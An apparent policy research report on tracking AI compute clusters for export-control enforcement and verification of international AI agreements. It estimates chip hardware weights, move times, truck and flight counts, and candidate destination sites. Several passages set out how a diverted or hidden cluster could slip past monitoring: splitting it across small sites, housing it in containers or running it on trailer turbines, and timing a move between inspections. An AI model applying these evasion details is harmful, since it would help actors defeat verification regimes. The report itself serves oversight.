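# Moving Large AI Compute Clusters and Monitoring Where They Are

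## What an AI cluster consists of and who wants to know where it is

An AI cluster is a large group of computers that share a fast network and work together on one job, such as training an AI model or answering its users' requests. AI chips, also called accelerators, do nearly all of the arithmetic. They are designed to do the many parallel calculations that AI models need. The biggest clusters fill campuses of purpose-built halls and draw as much electricity as a large city. The halls are fixed, but a crew can unplug the computers, truck them to another country and restart them there if power and cooling are available.

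Several groups want to know when AI clusters are moved. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have reached China anyway. Researchers have also drafted international agreements on AI that could work only if inspectors knew where the chips were. How hard it is to enforce the export controls or verify such agreements depends a good deal on the physical properties of the hardware.

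### From a single chip to a data center

An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Server makers usually buy the chips on boards of eight. A board of eight H100s, which Nvidia released in 2022, weighs 24 kg and typically draws 5.6 kW, according to Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*. One fit person can lift the board, and its chips would cost about $270,000 at their release price of $34,000 each.

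With ordinary processors, memory, network cards, fans and power supplies added, the board becomes a server, the smallest unit that works by itself. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip H100 server at 130 kg, with a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. The current equivalent, the DGX B300, weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW. Packaged, it weighs 208 kg, and two people with a pallet jack can handle the box, which Nvidia lists at roughly 1.1 by 0.7 by 1.2 meters.

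A rack-scale system is much bigger. The GB300 NVL72 puts 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in one cabinet and links the chips so tightly that they behave almost like a single processor. HPE, one of the firms that sell it, lists the rack's weight as about 1,500 kg when filled with coolant, and says it normally draws 132 kW and peaks at about 155 kW. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kW.

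Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such machines were too big to smuggle. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, gives reason to doubt this. It reports that Chinese loan filings place a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data center, though how the rack got there is unclear. A rack's weight is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the rack can be taken apart. Lenovo, which sells its own version, puts the chips in 18 trays of 29 kg, with four chips in each. All 72 chips could therefore leave the building in 18 pieces weighing 522 kg in total. At the other end, the trays would still need a cabinet to supply their power, coolant and links, and an empty cabinet weighs 185 kg.

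Clusters grow by adding copies of a standard unit. Nvidia's unit for H100 clusters is 32 servers, which hold 256 chips. For the newer racks, Gigabyte's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes a unit of 16 compute racks and eight management racks that holds 1,152 chips. Based on HPE's power figure, the compute racks alone would draw over 2 MW.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, for example, takes 1,250 servers, which together weigh 163 tonnes, excluding racks and network equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates that much computing power with a facility of about 10 MW. This is a round figure, and the power draw depends on what is counted. The eight-chip boards typically draw 7 MW in total, and the servers can draw up to 12.75 MW. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, typically draws about twice the rated power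 of its chips, or about 14 MW here. Anyone who infers the number of chips from an electricity bill can be wrong by a factor of two if they confuse the chips' power with the whole site's.

| Unit | AI chips | Weight | Height × width × depth | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 board | 8 | 24 kg | – | 5.6 kW typical | Nvidia |
| DGX H100 server | 8 | 130 kg | 36 × 48 × 90 cm | 10.2 kW maximum | Nvidia |
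| DGX B300 server | 8 | 168 kg | 44 × 48 × 90 cm | 14.5 kW | Nvidia |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | about 1,500 kg | 250 × 60 × 107 cm | 132 kW, peak about 155 kW | HPE |
| 1,250 DGX H100 servers | 10,000 | 163 tonnes | – | 12.75 MW maximum | calculated from Nvidia |

The largest AI clusters are data center campuses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, an 875-acre campus that requires about a gigawatt of power, enough for the population of Seattle, and costs $32 billion, including the computers. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

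### Measuring computing power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

The difference matters to a monitor because a small cluster can finish a large computation if it has enough time. An H100 performs at best about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that leading labs now widely use. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would finish in about a month, and 10,000 would need nine or ten months. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so both would take longer, but the smaller cluster would still need at most about ten times as long if it ran at least as efficiently as the larger one.

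Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specified speeds and ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Another drawback for monitoring is that inspectors and customs officers count boxes and serial numbers, so they have to convert these to H100-equivalents to judge how much a missing box matters.

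Newer hardware weighs less for the same computing power. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists the weight of an eight-chip board of B200s, the H100's successor, as 32 kg. The board's 8-bit speed is 2.25 times that of the H100 board, so weight per H100-equivalent fell from 3 kg to about 1.8 kg. The chips in a GB300 rack are at least as fast as the B200, so a rack is equivalent to roughly 160 H100s. About 62 racks would match 10,000 H100s and weigh about 93 tonnes, including cabinets and coolant, compared with 163 tonnes for the H100 servers alone.

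### What can move and what stays behind

The chips, trays, servers, whole racks, and network switches and cables in the computing hall can all be moved. The buildings, grid connection, substation and cooling plant stay in place. A crane can lift a backup generator, but the generator is part of the site's electrical system and would be of little use without the rest of it.

Cooling restricts where the newest hardware can run more than weight does. In a GB300 rack, liquid carries off about 90% of the heat. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and out of the rack to a distribution unit, a heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's water. That water then flows to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. HPE's distribution unit stands in the row with the racks and serves at most eight of them. A crew could move the unit with the racks, but it only works in a building with a water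 loop to connect it to. The DGX B300 server is cooled by a strong flow of room air at 10 to 30°C, so many more buildings could house one.

The fixed equipment also makes a site recognizable. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. These features show that a site could run a large number of chips, but they are poor evidence of which chips are inside or whose work the chips are doing. A truckload of servers can also leave without changing the building's exterior.

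### Why governments try to control chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can cross a border as files, but computing power has to come from physical hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes computing power the easiest of the three to place under controls that others can check. Very few firms supply it, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

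Chips can be counted, then, but no one has counted them. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have an upper bound about double the lower one. A longer-term worry is that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss. To be safe, Harack and colleagues assume both, and conclude that a verification scheme would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

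### Who is watching

The rack in Shanghai is a good way to see how differently the interested parties look at the same object.

An export-control agency needs to establish whether a chip has left the country where it is allowed to be. In the US, that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It has always been illegal to ship chips of the GB300's generation, which Nvidia calls Blackwell, to China without a US license. Once a rack of them is in Shanghai without one, the violation has happened, and the exact building matters mainly as evidence. BIS calls this diversion, meaning that hardware goes to a place or user other than the authorized one. Nobody knows precisely how much hardware is diverted, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate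 of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

A chipmaker or server maker has to work out whether its customer is who it says it is and whether that customer will keep the goods. This is hard because servers often change hands several times before anyone installs them. The Shanghai rack's serial number appeared in the paperwork for a 96 million yuan bank loan, for which the rack was collateral. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm, had built the rack. Gigabyte said that it complies with the law but would not say to whom it had sold the rack.

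Sellers also earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with business ties to the firm that pledged the rack. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg writes that it has no evidence of its own that the company diverted Nvidia hardware to the Shanghai site.

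Inspectors for an international agreement, who so far exist only in proposals, would have the most demanding task. They would have to account for all the hardware, wherever it is and whoever owns it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, that means making sure chips in monitored facilities are not used to break the rules, bringing every newly made chip into such a facility, and finding undeclared existing chips. BIS can count a single seized shipment as a success, but inspectors would fail if they missed enough hardware for a forbidden training run, however much they had found.

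Public information would give such inspectors only a starting point. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Unidentified Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners holds the rest. Knowing which company has the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only about 15% of the chips.

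## Estimating how long a cluster takes to move

A monitor needs to know how quickly a cluster can be moved and running again, because any record of its location is out of date once the move begins. Transporting the hardware by road or air takes a few days at most. Rebuilding and testing the network at the new site usually takes longer, but there are few published timings for that work.

### The steps of a move

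To move a cluster, an operator first saves the job it is running. Training software regularly writes a checkpoint, a file that records the model's current state, so stopping a run loses only the work since the last save. The operator can send the checkpoint across a border over the network, and one that only wants computing power somewhere else can rent chips there and leave its own in place. Chips that answer users' requests are harder to switch off, because other chips have to take over their traffic.

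A crew can unplug an air-cooled server as soon as it has shut down, but liquid-cooled racks take more work. Lenovo ships its GB300 racks without water and fills the pipes with pressurized nitrogen. A dry rack can be transported at −40 to 70°C, but one that still holds deionized water has to stay above 5°C. The tools listed in Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* include a pump, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder, caps for the connectors and a spill kit. The pump moves about 30 liters a minute, so the pumping is quick. Connecting hoses, blowing out the leftover coolant and charging the pipes with nitrogen probably take most of the time, and the crew has to repeat these steps for every rack.

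Next, the crew disconnects the cables. If a rack-scale system travels whole, its internal wiring stays in place, so the crew only has to detach the power leads, coolant hoses and cables to other racks.

Packing depends on whether the servers leave individually or in whole racks. Nvidia ships each H100 server in its own corrugated box on its own pallet, according to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. Whole racks need more care. In its guide to an older series of racks, HP warns against tipping them and calls for padded vans with air suspension if a rack contains parts that HP has not qualified for shipping. Nefab, a packaging company, writes that most failures happen during loading, unloading and repositioning, not on the long-haul leg. A single bump in the road can shake a GPU loose from its socket, according to Flexport's *Mission-critical freight requires a mission-critical partner*.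 Nefab and Flexport both earn money from careful handling, which is a reason to trust their warnings slightly less.

Cold weather can add a day at the destination, because moisture condenses on cold electronics in a warm room. For an older storage cabinet, the *72-Inch Cabinet Site Preparation and Installation Guide* recommends leaving equipment crated for at least 24 hours if it arrives in freezing weather. Unpacking also involves many small steps. Under Lenovo's instructions for a rack about as tall as a GB300 system, the crew undoes at least 24 screws and bolts, raises the leveling feet and screws a ramp to the pallet before rolling the rack off.

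Re-cabling is probably the slowest physical step. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* limits cables in InfiniBand, the fast network that links many AI servers, to 50 meters. A hall with a different shape needs a new layout, and some of the old cables will no longer fit. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post from an installation contractor, puts the fiber work at 2.8 hours per GB300 rack for an experienced crew of two, or 7.5 hours if the crew has to build the cables on site. This is one contractor's average, so it is only a rough guide. At 2.8 hours each, the 139 racks that hold 10,000 chips would take 389 crew-hours, or about five days for ten crews on eight-hour shifts. If the crews had to build the cables on site, they would need 13 days.

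The operator also has to rewrite the network settings for the new building. The settings file in Nvidia's *Appendix* on network deployment covers address ranges, time servers and a map of which equipment sits in which rack. The operator then tests the systems. Nvidia (2025) recommends stress-testing a GB200 system, the GB300's predecessor, before it goes into production. The test takes about 20 minutes, and all the systems can run it at once. Faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together take longer to find, because one bad cable can slow the whole job.

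Much of the work can overlap. The 1,250 servers make up about 39 of Nvidia's 32-server units, and one crew can wire the first unit at the new site while another unplugs the twentieth at the old one. The total time is roughly the time the slowest step takes for all 39 units, plus the time the other steps take for one unit. If wiring took three hours per unit around the clock, and the other steps took four days for one unit, the whole move would take about nine days. The final test cannot overlap, because the last unit must be in place first. An operator with time to prepare can shorten the slowest step by laying cables and installing empty cabinets at the destination before switching anything off, and a monitor at the old site would not see this preparation.

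### Trucks and aircraft for 10,000 chips

A quick way to estimate how many trucks a move needs is to divide the cluster's weight by what one truck can carry, which is about 20 tonnes for a standard American semi-trailer. The 1,250 H100 servers weigh 163 tonnes, so they would need nine trucks. The 139 GB300 racks weigh about 208 tonnes with coolant, based on HPE's figure, so they would need eleven. Both estimates are slightly low, for different reasons.

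For the servers, the quick method leaves out the packaging. A boxed H100 server on its pallet weighs 191 kg, which brings the total to 239 tonnes, or 12 trucks by weight. But the boxes fill the trailer floor before they reach the weight limit. Each box is 97 cm tall with a base of 71 by 118 cm, so two fit side by side across a trailer and 22 fit along its 16 meters, for 44 in a layer. If the crew stacks them two high, a trailer holds 88 boxes weighing 17 tonnes, and the move takes 15 trucks. If the boxes are too weak to stack, it takes 29. The newer DGX B300 is heavier, at about 260 tonnes for 1,250 boxed machines, but needs the same number of trucks because its box has the same footprint. A crew that moved the servers without boxes could get back to nine trucks but would probably break more servers.

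A trailer loaded with racks reaches its weight limit before it runs out of floor space. Crates add weight, and other versions of the rack are heavier than HPE's. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9712*, for example, weighs 1,590 kg with coolant. At 1.8 tonnes per crated rack, a trailer can carry 11 racks, so 139 racks need 13 trucks.

Getting the racks to the truck may be harder than driving them to their destination. HPE's version is 2.5 meters tall and has to stay upright, which leaves about 20 cm for the pallet and crate in a trailer with 2.7 meters of headroom. TransPak, a crate maker, reinforces the bases of its heavy-rack crates with steel to keep them within the height limit. For moving an older rack, Lenovo advises checking that every doorway is at least 2.03 meters high, no ramp is steeper than ten degrees, and the whole route can bear the weight. A GB300 rack would not fit through a 2.03-meter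 doorway. It also puts about 2.3 tonnes on each square meter it stands on, several times what an ordinary office floor can carry.

Movers can solve most of these problems with a loading dock and a forklift, neither of which is hard to find. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China. The alleged operation used forklifts and shipping containers, according to GZERO Media.

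At the destination, crews need space to hold the servers before installing them. Nvidia calls for a secure receiving area, separate from the computing hall, where crews take equipment off its pallets and leave the packaging behind. In a single layer, 1,250 boxes would cover about 1,050 square meters, the area of four tennis courts. Few data centers keep that much floor empty, so the trucks would probably have to arrive in batches.

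The estimates for aircraft are similar. A Boeing 747-8 freighter carries about 135 tonnes and has room for 34 pallets on its main deck and 12 in the lower holds. Each pallet holds eight boxed servers in one layer. With two layers on the main deck and one below, the aircraft holds 640 servers, so two flights would carry all 1,250 with hardly any room left. Without stacking, the move would take four flights. Racks are too tall for the lower holds, but about 75 could stand on the main deck before the aircraft reached its weight limit, so 139 racks would also take two flights. The smaller Boeing 777 freighter, which carries about 100 tonnes, would need three flights for either load.

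| 10,000 chips as | Weight before packing | Packed weight | Trucks | 747-8 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 DGX H100 servers | 163 tonnes | 239 tonnes | 15 stacked, 29 unstacked | 2 stacked, 4 unstacked |
| 139 GB300 racks | about 208 tonnes with coolant | about 250 tonnes | 13 | 2 |

Smaller shipments don't need a special flight. The Straits Times reported that a shipment worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The unit price was $264,108, which implies about 42 units and is in the range for servers with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. In Nvidia's packaging, 42 H100 servers would weigh 8 tonnes, a small part of what one cargo plane can carry.

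An operator who lacks enough trucks, or doors that are tall enough, can also ship the trays without their cabinets. The 2,500 trays that hold 10,000 GB300 chips weigh 73 tonnes. The trays that link the chips within each rack bring the total to 94 tonnes, or five truckloads, not counting packaging. The crew would then have to cap and reconnect thousands of coolant connectors.

### Scaling up to 100,000 chips

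Ten times as many chips need about ten times as many vehicles: 143 trucks for stacked H100 servers or 127 for GB300 racks, and about 20 flights for either. But the racks carry far more computing power. Sixty-two of them match 10,000 H100s, so six trucks of racks can replace 15 trucks of servers. Anyone counting trucks to estimate how much computing power left a site therefore has to know which generation of hardware the trucks carried.

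Moving ten times as much hardware need not take ten times as long, because a bigger operator can hire more people. If four loading docks worked around the clock and each truck took two hours, 143 trucks could leave in three days. Wiring 1,389 racks at Introl's pace takes about 3,900 crew-hours, or 49 working days for ten crews and under ten days for fifty. Finding fifty experienced crews at short notice may be the harder problem, especially if the operator wants to keep the move secret.

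### Twitter's Sacramento data center

The best-known hurried move took place in December 2022, two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk wanted to move Twitter's servers from a data center in Sacramento to a cheaper one in Portland. Twitter's managers said the move would take time and careful planning, according to Futurism. Instead of waiting, Musk went to Sacramento with relatives and a few employees and began pulling out racks.

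According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Gruber (2023), one contractor was supposed to lift the floor panels with suction cups, and others would crawl underneath to disconnect the electric cables and the rods that brace the racks against earthquakes. Musk instead pried up the panels with a borrowed pocket knife and crawled under the floor himself. Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* recounts that the crew wheeled the equipment out without crates and tied it down with store-bought straps. Four racks were already on the truck when NTT, the landlord, ordered a halt and one of its executives told Musk that moving racks was impossible without a team of experts.

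The crew used every available truck in Sacramento and moved over 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider, and Twitter's infrastructure team moved the rest in January. Futurism reports 700 servers, which would be a much smaller job because one rack holds many servers. If the figure is for racks, the pace was about 233 a day. At that rate, a crew could clear 139 AI racks in less than a day and 1,389 in six days. These times cover only getting racks out of the building, and getting Twitter's racks working in Portland was a separate job.

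The faults that followed came mostly from losing the Sacramento site, not from rough handling. Sacramento had been one of Twitter's three main data centers. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022) reported that an outage lasting several hours hit more than 10,000 US users days after staff disconnected the site. Three people familiar with Twitter's systems believed that Sacramento could have provided backup and made the outage less severe. Musk later told the BBC that he had thought the site was redundant, but that much of the software was hard-coded to depend on it. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling the result "quite catastrophic." Business Insider also links the shortage of servers to the glitches that spoiled Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign launch on Twitter in 2023.

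A monitor that relies on manufacturers' guides and landlords' advice could therefore overestimate how long a move takes. These sources describe how to move equipment without damaging it, but an operator in a hurry can skip most of the precautions and accept some broken machines.

### Bitcoin miners leaving China

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialized computers that make guesses at a mathematical puzzle. When China cracked down on mining in June 2021, miners there had to switch off, hide or leave. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports the network's total speed in exahashes per second, or billions of billions of guesses per second. The speed fell by about 70%, to a low of 57 on June 27, 2021. It then took just under six months to recover, reaching 194, almost its level before the ban, on December 21.

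The total includes new machines and machines that never left, as well as machines that moved, so it doesn't show how long it takes to move an industry abroad. Mining in the US was already growing quickly, from 16 exahashes per second in January 2021 to 26 in June. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share had also been falling sharply before the crackdown, so some miners may have started moving early.

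China's reported mining capacity fell to practically zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites within a month. It thinks it more likely that many of them kept running throughout and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, so that some of the apparent exodus involved no physical move. Its data came from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and report where they appear to be connecting from. The same method placed 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where the Centre knew of no significant mining.

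The moves that did happen depended heavily on finding electricity. Kazakhstan's share of the network reached 18% in August 2021, but power outages and an internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work. AI clusters depend at least as much on having enough power at their destination.

### How AI clusters differ

Mining computers work independently and send little data, so an owner can restart them one at a time in almost any building with power and a basic internet connection. A large training run needs thousands of chips on a fast network, and the newest chips also need liquid cooling. An AI cluster should therefore take longer to restart than the same number of mining computers. It is also harder to scatter among small hidden sites, at least with current training methods.

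Twitter's racks are closer to AI hardware in size and handling, but Twitter had to keep a website running for millions of people. An AI developer can pause a training run for weeks without any user noticing. The main cost of a pause is idle hardware. At their release price, 10,000 H100s cost $340 million, so if they stay useful for about four years, each idle week wastes roughly $1.6 million.

### Likely move times

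The estimates below are for a move to a building that already has enough power and cooling. The hurried times assume ten crews for 10,000 chips and fifty for 100,000. These crews clear racks at about Twitter's pace, wire them at Introl's, and then spend between a few days and two weeks on testing. The careful times allow for proper packing, fewer crews and more testing. They fit the claim in Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* that standard units cut the time to deploy a new cluster from months to weeks, though Nvidia is describing a product it sells.

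| AI chips | GB300 racks or H100 servers | Trucks | Hurried move | Careful move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 or 125 | 2 | 3–7 days | 1–3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 139 or 1,250 | 13–15 | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 weeks |
| 100,000 | 1,389 or 12,500 | 127–143 | 3–6 weeks | 2–4 months |

These figures are rough, and the testing time is the least certain part. They measure the time until the whole cluster is running, but the first few thousand chips of a 100,000-chip cluster could be running again within a week or two, while trucks were still leaving the old site. If inspectors visited every three months and a hurried move of 10,000 chips began just after they left, the chips could run elsewhere for more than two months before inspectors found the hall empty.

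## Working out where a moved cluster could run

A moved cluster can only run in a building with enough electricity and cooling, so a monitor who has lost track of one can start by listing such buildings. The power requirement rules out the most candidates. A few hundred data centers could power a 100 MW cluster, but a 0.1 MW cluster could run in millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

### What a destination needs

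Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent is about right for the newest hardware. The 62 GB300 racks that match 10,000 H100s normally draw about 8 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 40%, based on the defaults in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which brings the site to 10–12 MW. Older chips need more power per H100-equivalent. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a single-building cluster that supplies about 11,500 H100-equivalents on 17 MW, or 1.5 kW each.

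Any list of destinations goes out of date as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a given amount of computing power would need about 90% less electricity after five years, and many buildings that are now too small would become possible destinations.

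A hurried move of 10,000 chips takes one or two weeks, so the destination must already have power. A grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI follows. Whoever plans the move must therefore find the power well beforehand, and a monitor can also list the possible destinations in advance.

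Most announced projects can stay off that list until they have power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that only a quarter of the power planned for data centers above 100 MW will end up in active use.

Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, so which buildings are suitable depends on how the hardware is cooled. Air-cooled H100 servers can go into an ordinary data center if the crew spreads them out. An ordinary rack has enough power for only one eight-chip server, so 10,000 chips would occupy 1,250 racks. Connecting that many racks would be awkward because InfiniBand cables are limited to 50 meters. A GB300 rack needs a water loop and as much power as 13 ordinary racks, so many older data centers would have to be rebuilt first.

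Floor strength mostly rules out upper stories. A GB300 rack loads the floor with 2.3 tonnes per square meter, so the safest place for it is a concrete slab on the ground, which factories and warehouses usually have. A single H100 server on the floor adds a load of only about 300 kg per square meter.

Most AI training happens offline, as Pilz and Heim (2023) point out in *Compute at Scale*, so a training cluster can sit far from any city and needs only a modest connection to send out the finished model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries in under half an hour. A cluster needs a faster and more reliable connection if it answers users' requests or trains a model jointly with other sites.

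The need for staff hardly narrows the search. Most data center jobs are in construction and few are in operation, according to the Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain*. The people who ran the cluster at its old site could also move with it.

A monitor should also avoid ruling out sites just because they lack backup equipment. Commercial data centers have spare cooling systems, batteries and diesel generators because their customers expect uninterrupted service. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint after a power cut, so someone hiding a cluster could do without most of this equipment.

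### Which buildings qualify at each size

| Site power | H100-equivalents | Usual cooling | Existing buildings that could serve | Data centers this size or larger, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | about 100 | packaged air conditioners | server rooms, workshops, small warehouses | 10,000–30,000 |
| 1 MW | about 1,000 | air-cooled chillers | small data centers, large offices, warehouses with added chillers | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
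| 10 MW | about 10,000 | cooling towers or large chiller plants | mid-size data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories | 335–1,325 |
| 100 MW or more | 100,000 or more | rows of large chillers or towers | data center campuses, the largest mines, heavy industry | 110–225 |

The counts are Pilz and Heim's, except the one for 1 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten inferred from the counts above and below it.

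At 0.1 MW, a monitor can learn almost nothing from the building. The load is about that of a mid-size commercial customer, and 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners of the kind that could cool it. A single GB300 rack draws slightly more than this, so anyone with a loading dock, a strong floor and a water loop could host one. The monitor would do better to investigate who could have obtained the hardware.

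A 1 MW cluster needs about 280 tons of refrigeration capacity, which one large air-cooled chiller can supply. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings tend to be big and account for 19% of floor space. Their chillers keep people comfortable, and many would have little spare capacity on a hot afternoon. A host would probably have to add a chiller, which is a much smaller job than building a data center.

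A 10 MW cluster has fewer possible sites than a smaller one, because few buildings have that much power. Cryptocurrency mines are an exception. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. A mine already has the grid connection, which takes the longest to obtain, but it may still need better cooling and an internal network before AI servers can run there.

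A government might also power a cluster with naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US has at least 100, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think that secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts of power for AI would be difficult but feasible for a state.

The sites that could host a cluster of 100 MW or more are few enough to check one by one, but the cluster might be split up. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers, each holding 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW. They think better methods for training across distant sites could make this workable, and that a state determined to break an agreement would willingly pay 30% more for the training run. If they are right, a monitor looking for a missing 100 MW cluster can't rule out 6 MW buildings.

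### How many possible hosts there are

Pilz and Heim's ranges date from July 2023 and are 70% confidence intervals. The two warned that they had probably undercounted small company data centers and Chinese ones. Nobody seems to have repeated their count by power capacity, but newer figures suggest that the number of data centers above 10 MW has grown beyond their range. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counted 1,360 large data centers run by hyperscale companies, the biggest cloud and internet firms, at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more in the pipeline. The count already exceeds Pilz and Heim's upper bound of 1,325, though Synergy does not use a 10 MW cutoff.

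Most of these buildings are well above 10 MW, at least in the US. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 of them, and its central estimate of their electricity use implies an average capacity of about 40 MW. The median building has 20,400 square meters of floor space. Such a building could house a 10,000-chip cluster in one corner if its owner switched off some of the existing equipment.

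Small sites are harder to count, partly because the term "data center" is loose. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) reports 696 data centers run by neoclouds, which are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. ABI Research projects just over 10,000 data centers of all kinds by 2030, which is about the low end of Pilz and Heim's range for 2023. They probably counted different things, since Pilz and Heim include anything above 0.1 MW.

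Ownership narrows the list further in a smuggling case. According to Synergy, hyperscale companies hold 48% of the world's data center capacity, and they are unlikely to install servers of unknown origin for a stranger. Another 20% belongs to colocation firms outside that group, which rent space to customers who bring their own machines, and 32% is in other companies' own facilities. A monitor looking for diverted servers would start with these last two groups and the neoclouds. This filter helps little if the suspect is a government, which can order any company on its territory to take the hardware.

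The best public list of AI sites, Epoch AI's database, is still far from complete. It tracked 75 sites in August 2026, and in December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79%. An earlier version covered about 15% of chips. Epoch AI warns that the database misses many sites below 100 MW, which are the ones a monitor would most need help finding.

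A monitor could map where large new sites could be built by borrowing a method from property developers. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) screens US land using maps of power lines, power plants, water and flood risk, and checks the results against more than 1,200 existing data centers. This method would not help to find a cluster in an old warehouse.

### Containers, trailers and empty factories

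A cluster's owner can get around some of these limits by housing the cluster in shipping containers. *Architecture for Modular Data Centers* (2007) proposed buying and running servers by the container, already filled and wired. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that about 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with its own cooling. Such a container needs only a flat yard with a 0.1 MW supply, so floor strength and room layout no longer matter. The wiring inside it can also stay in place during a move. Larger clusters are harder to handle this way, because 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill 100 containers and someone would still have to connect them. Manufacturers also sell prefabricated data centers of about 1 MW.

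A moved cluster could also run on trailer-mounted gas turbines, the largest of which produce about 30 MW, enough for 20,000 H100s. The owner would not have to wait for a grid connection but would need a supply of fuel. Running a 10 MW site on diesel at 35% efficiency would take about 70,000 liters a day, or roughly two tanker trucks, so a site without a gas pipeline would need regular deliveries. Turbines are also scarce, and Brookings notes that supply chains for both the gas and the equipment used in on-site power plants are strained. In the US, the turbines need an air-quality permit.

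Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example of what a determined owner can do. xAI started with an empty factory, according to the directory *Every data center we’re tracking*, and Epoch AI dates the launch to August 2024. xAI says the first 100,000 H100s took 122 days to build out. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company parked gas turbines on trailers outside.

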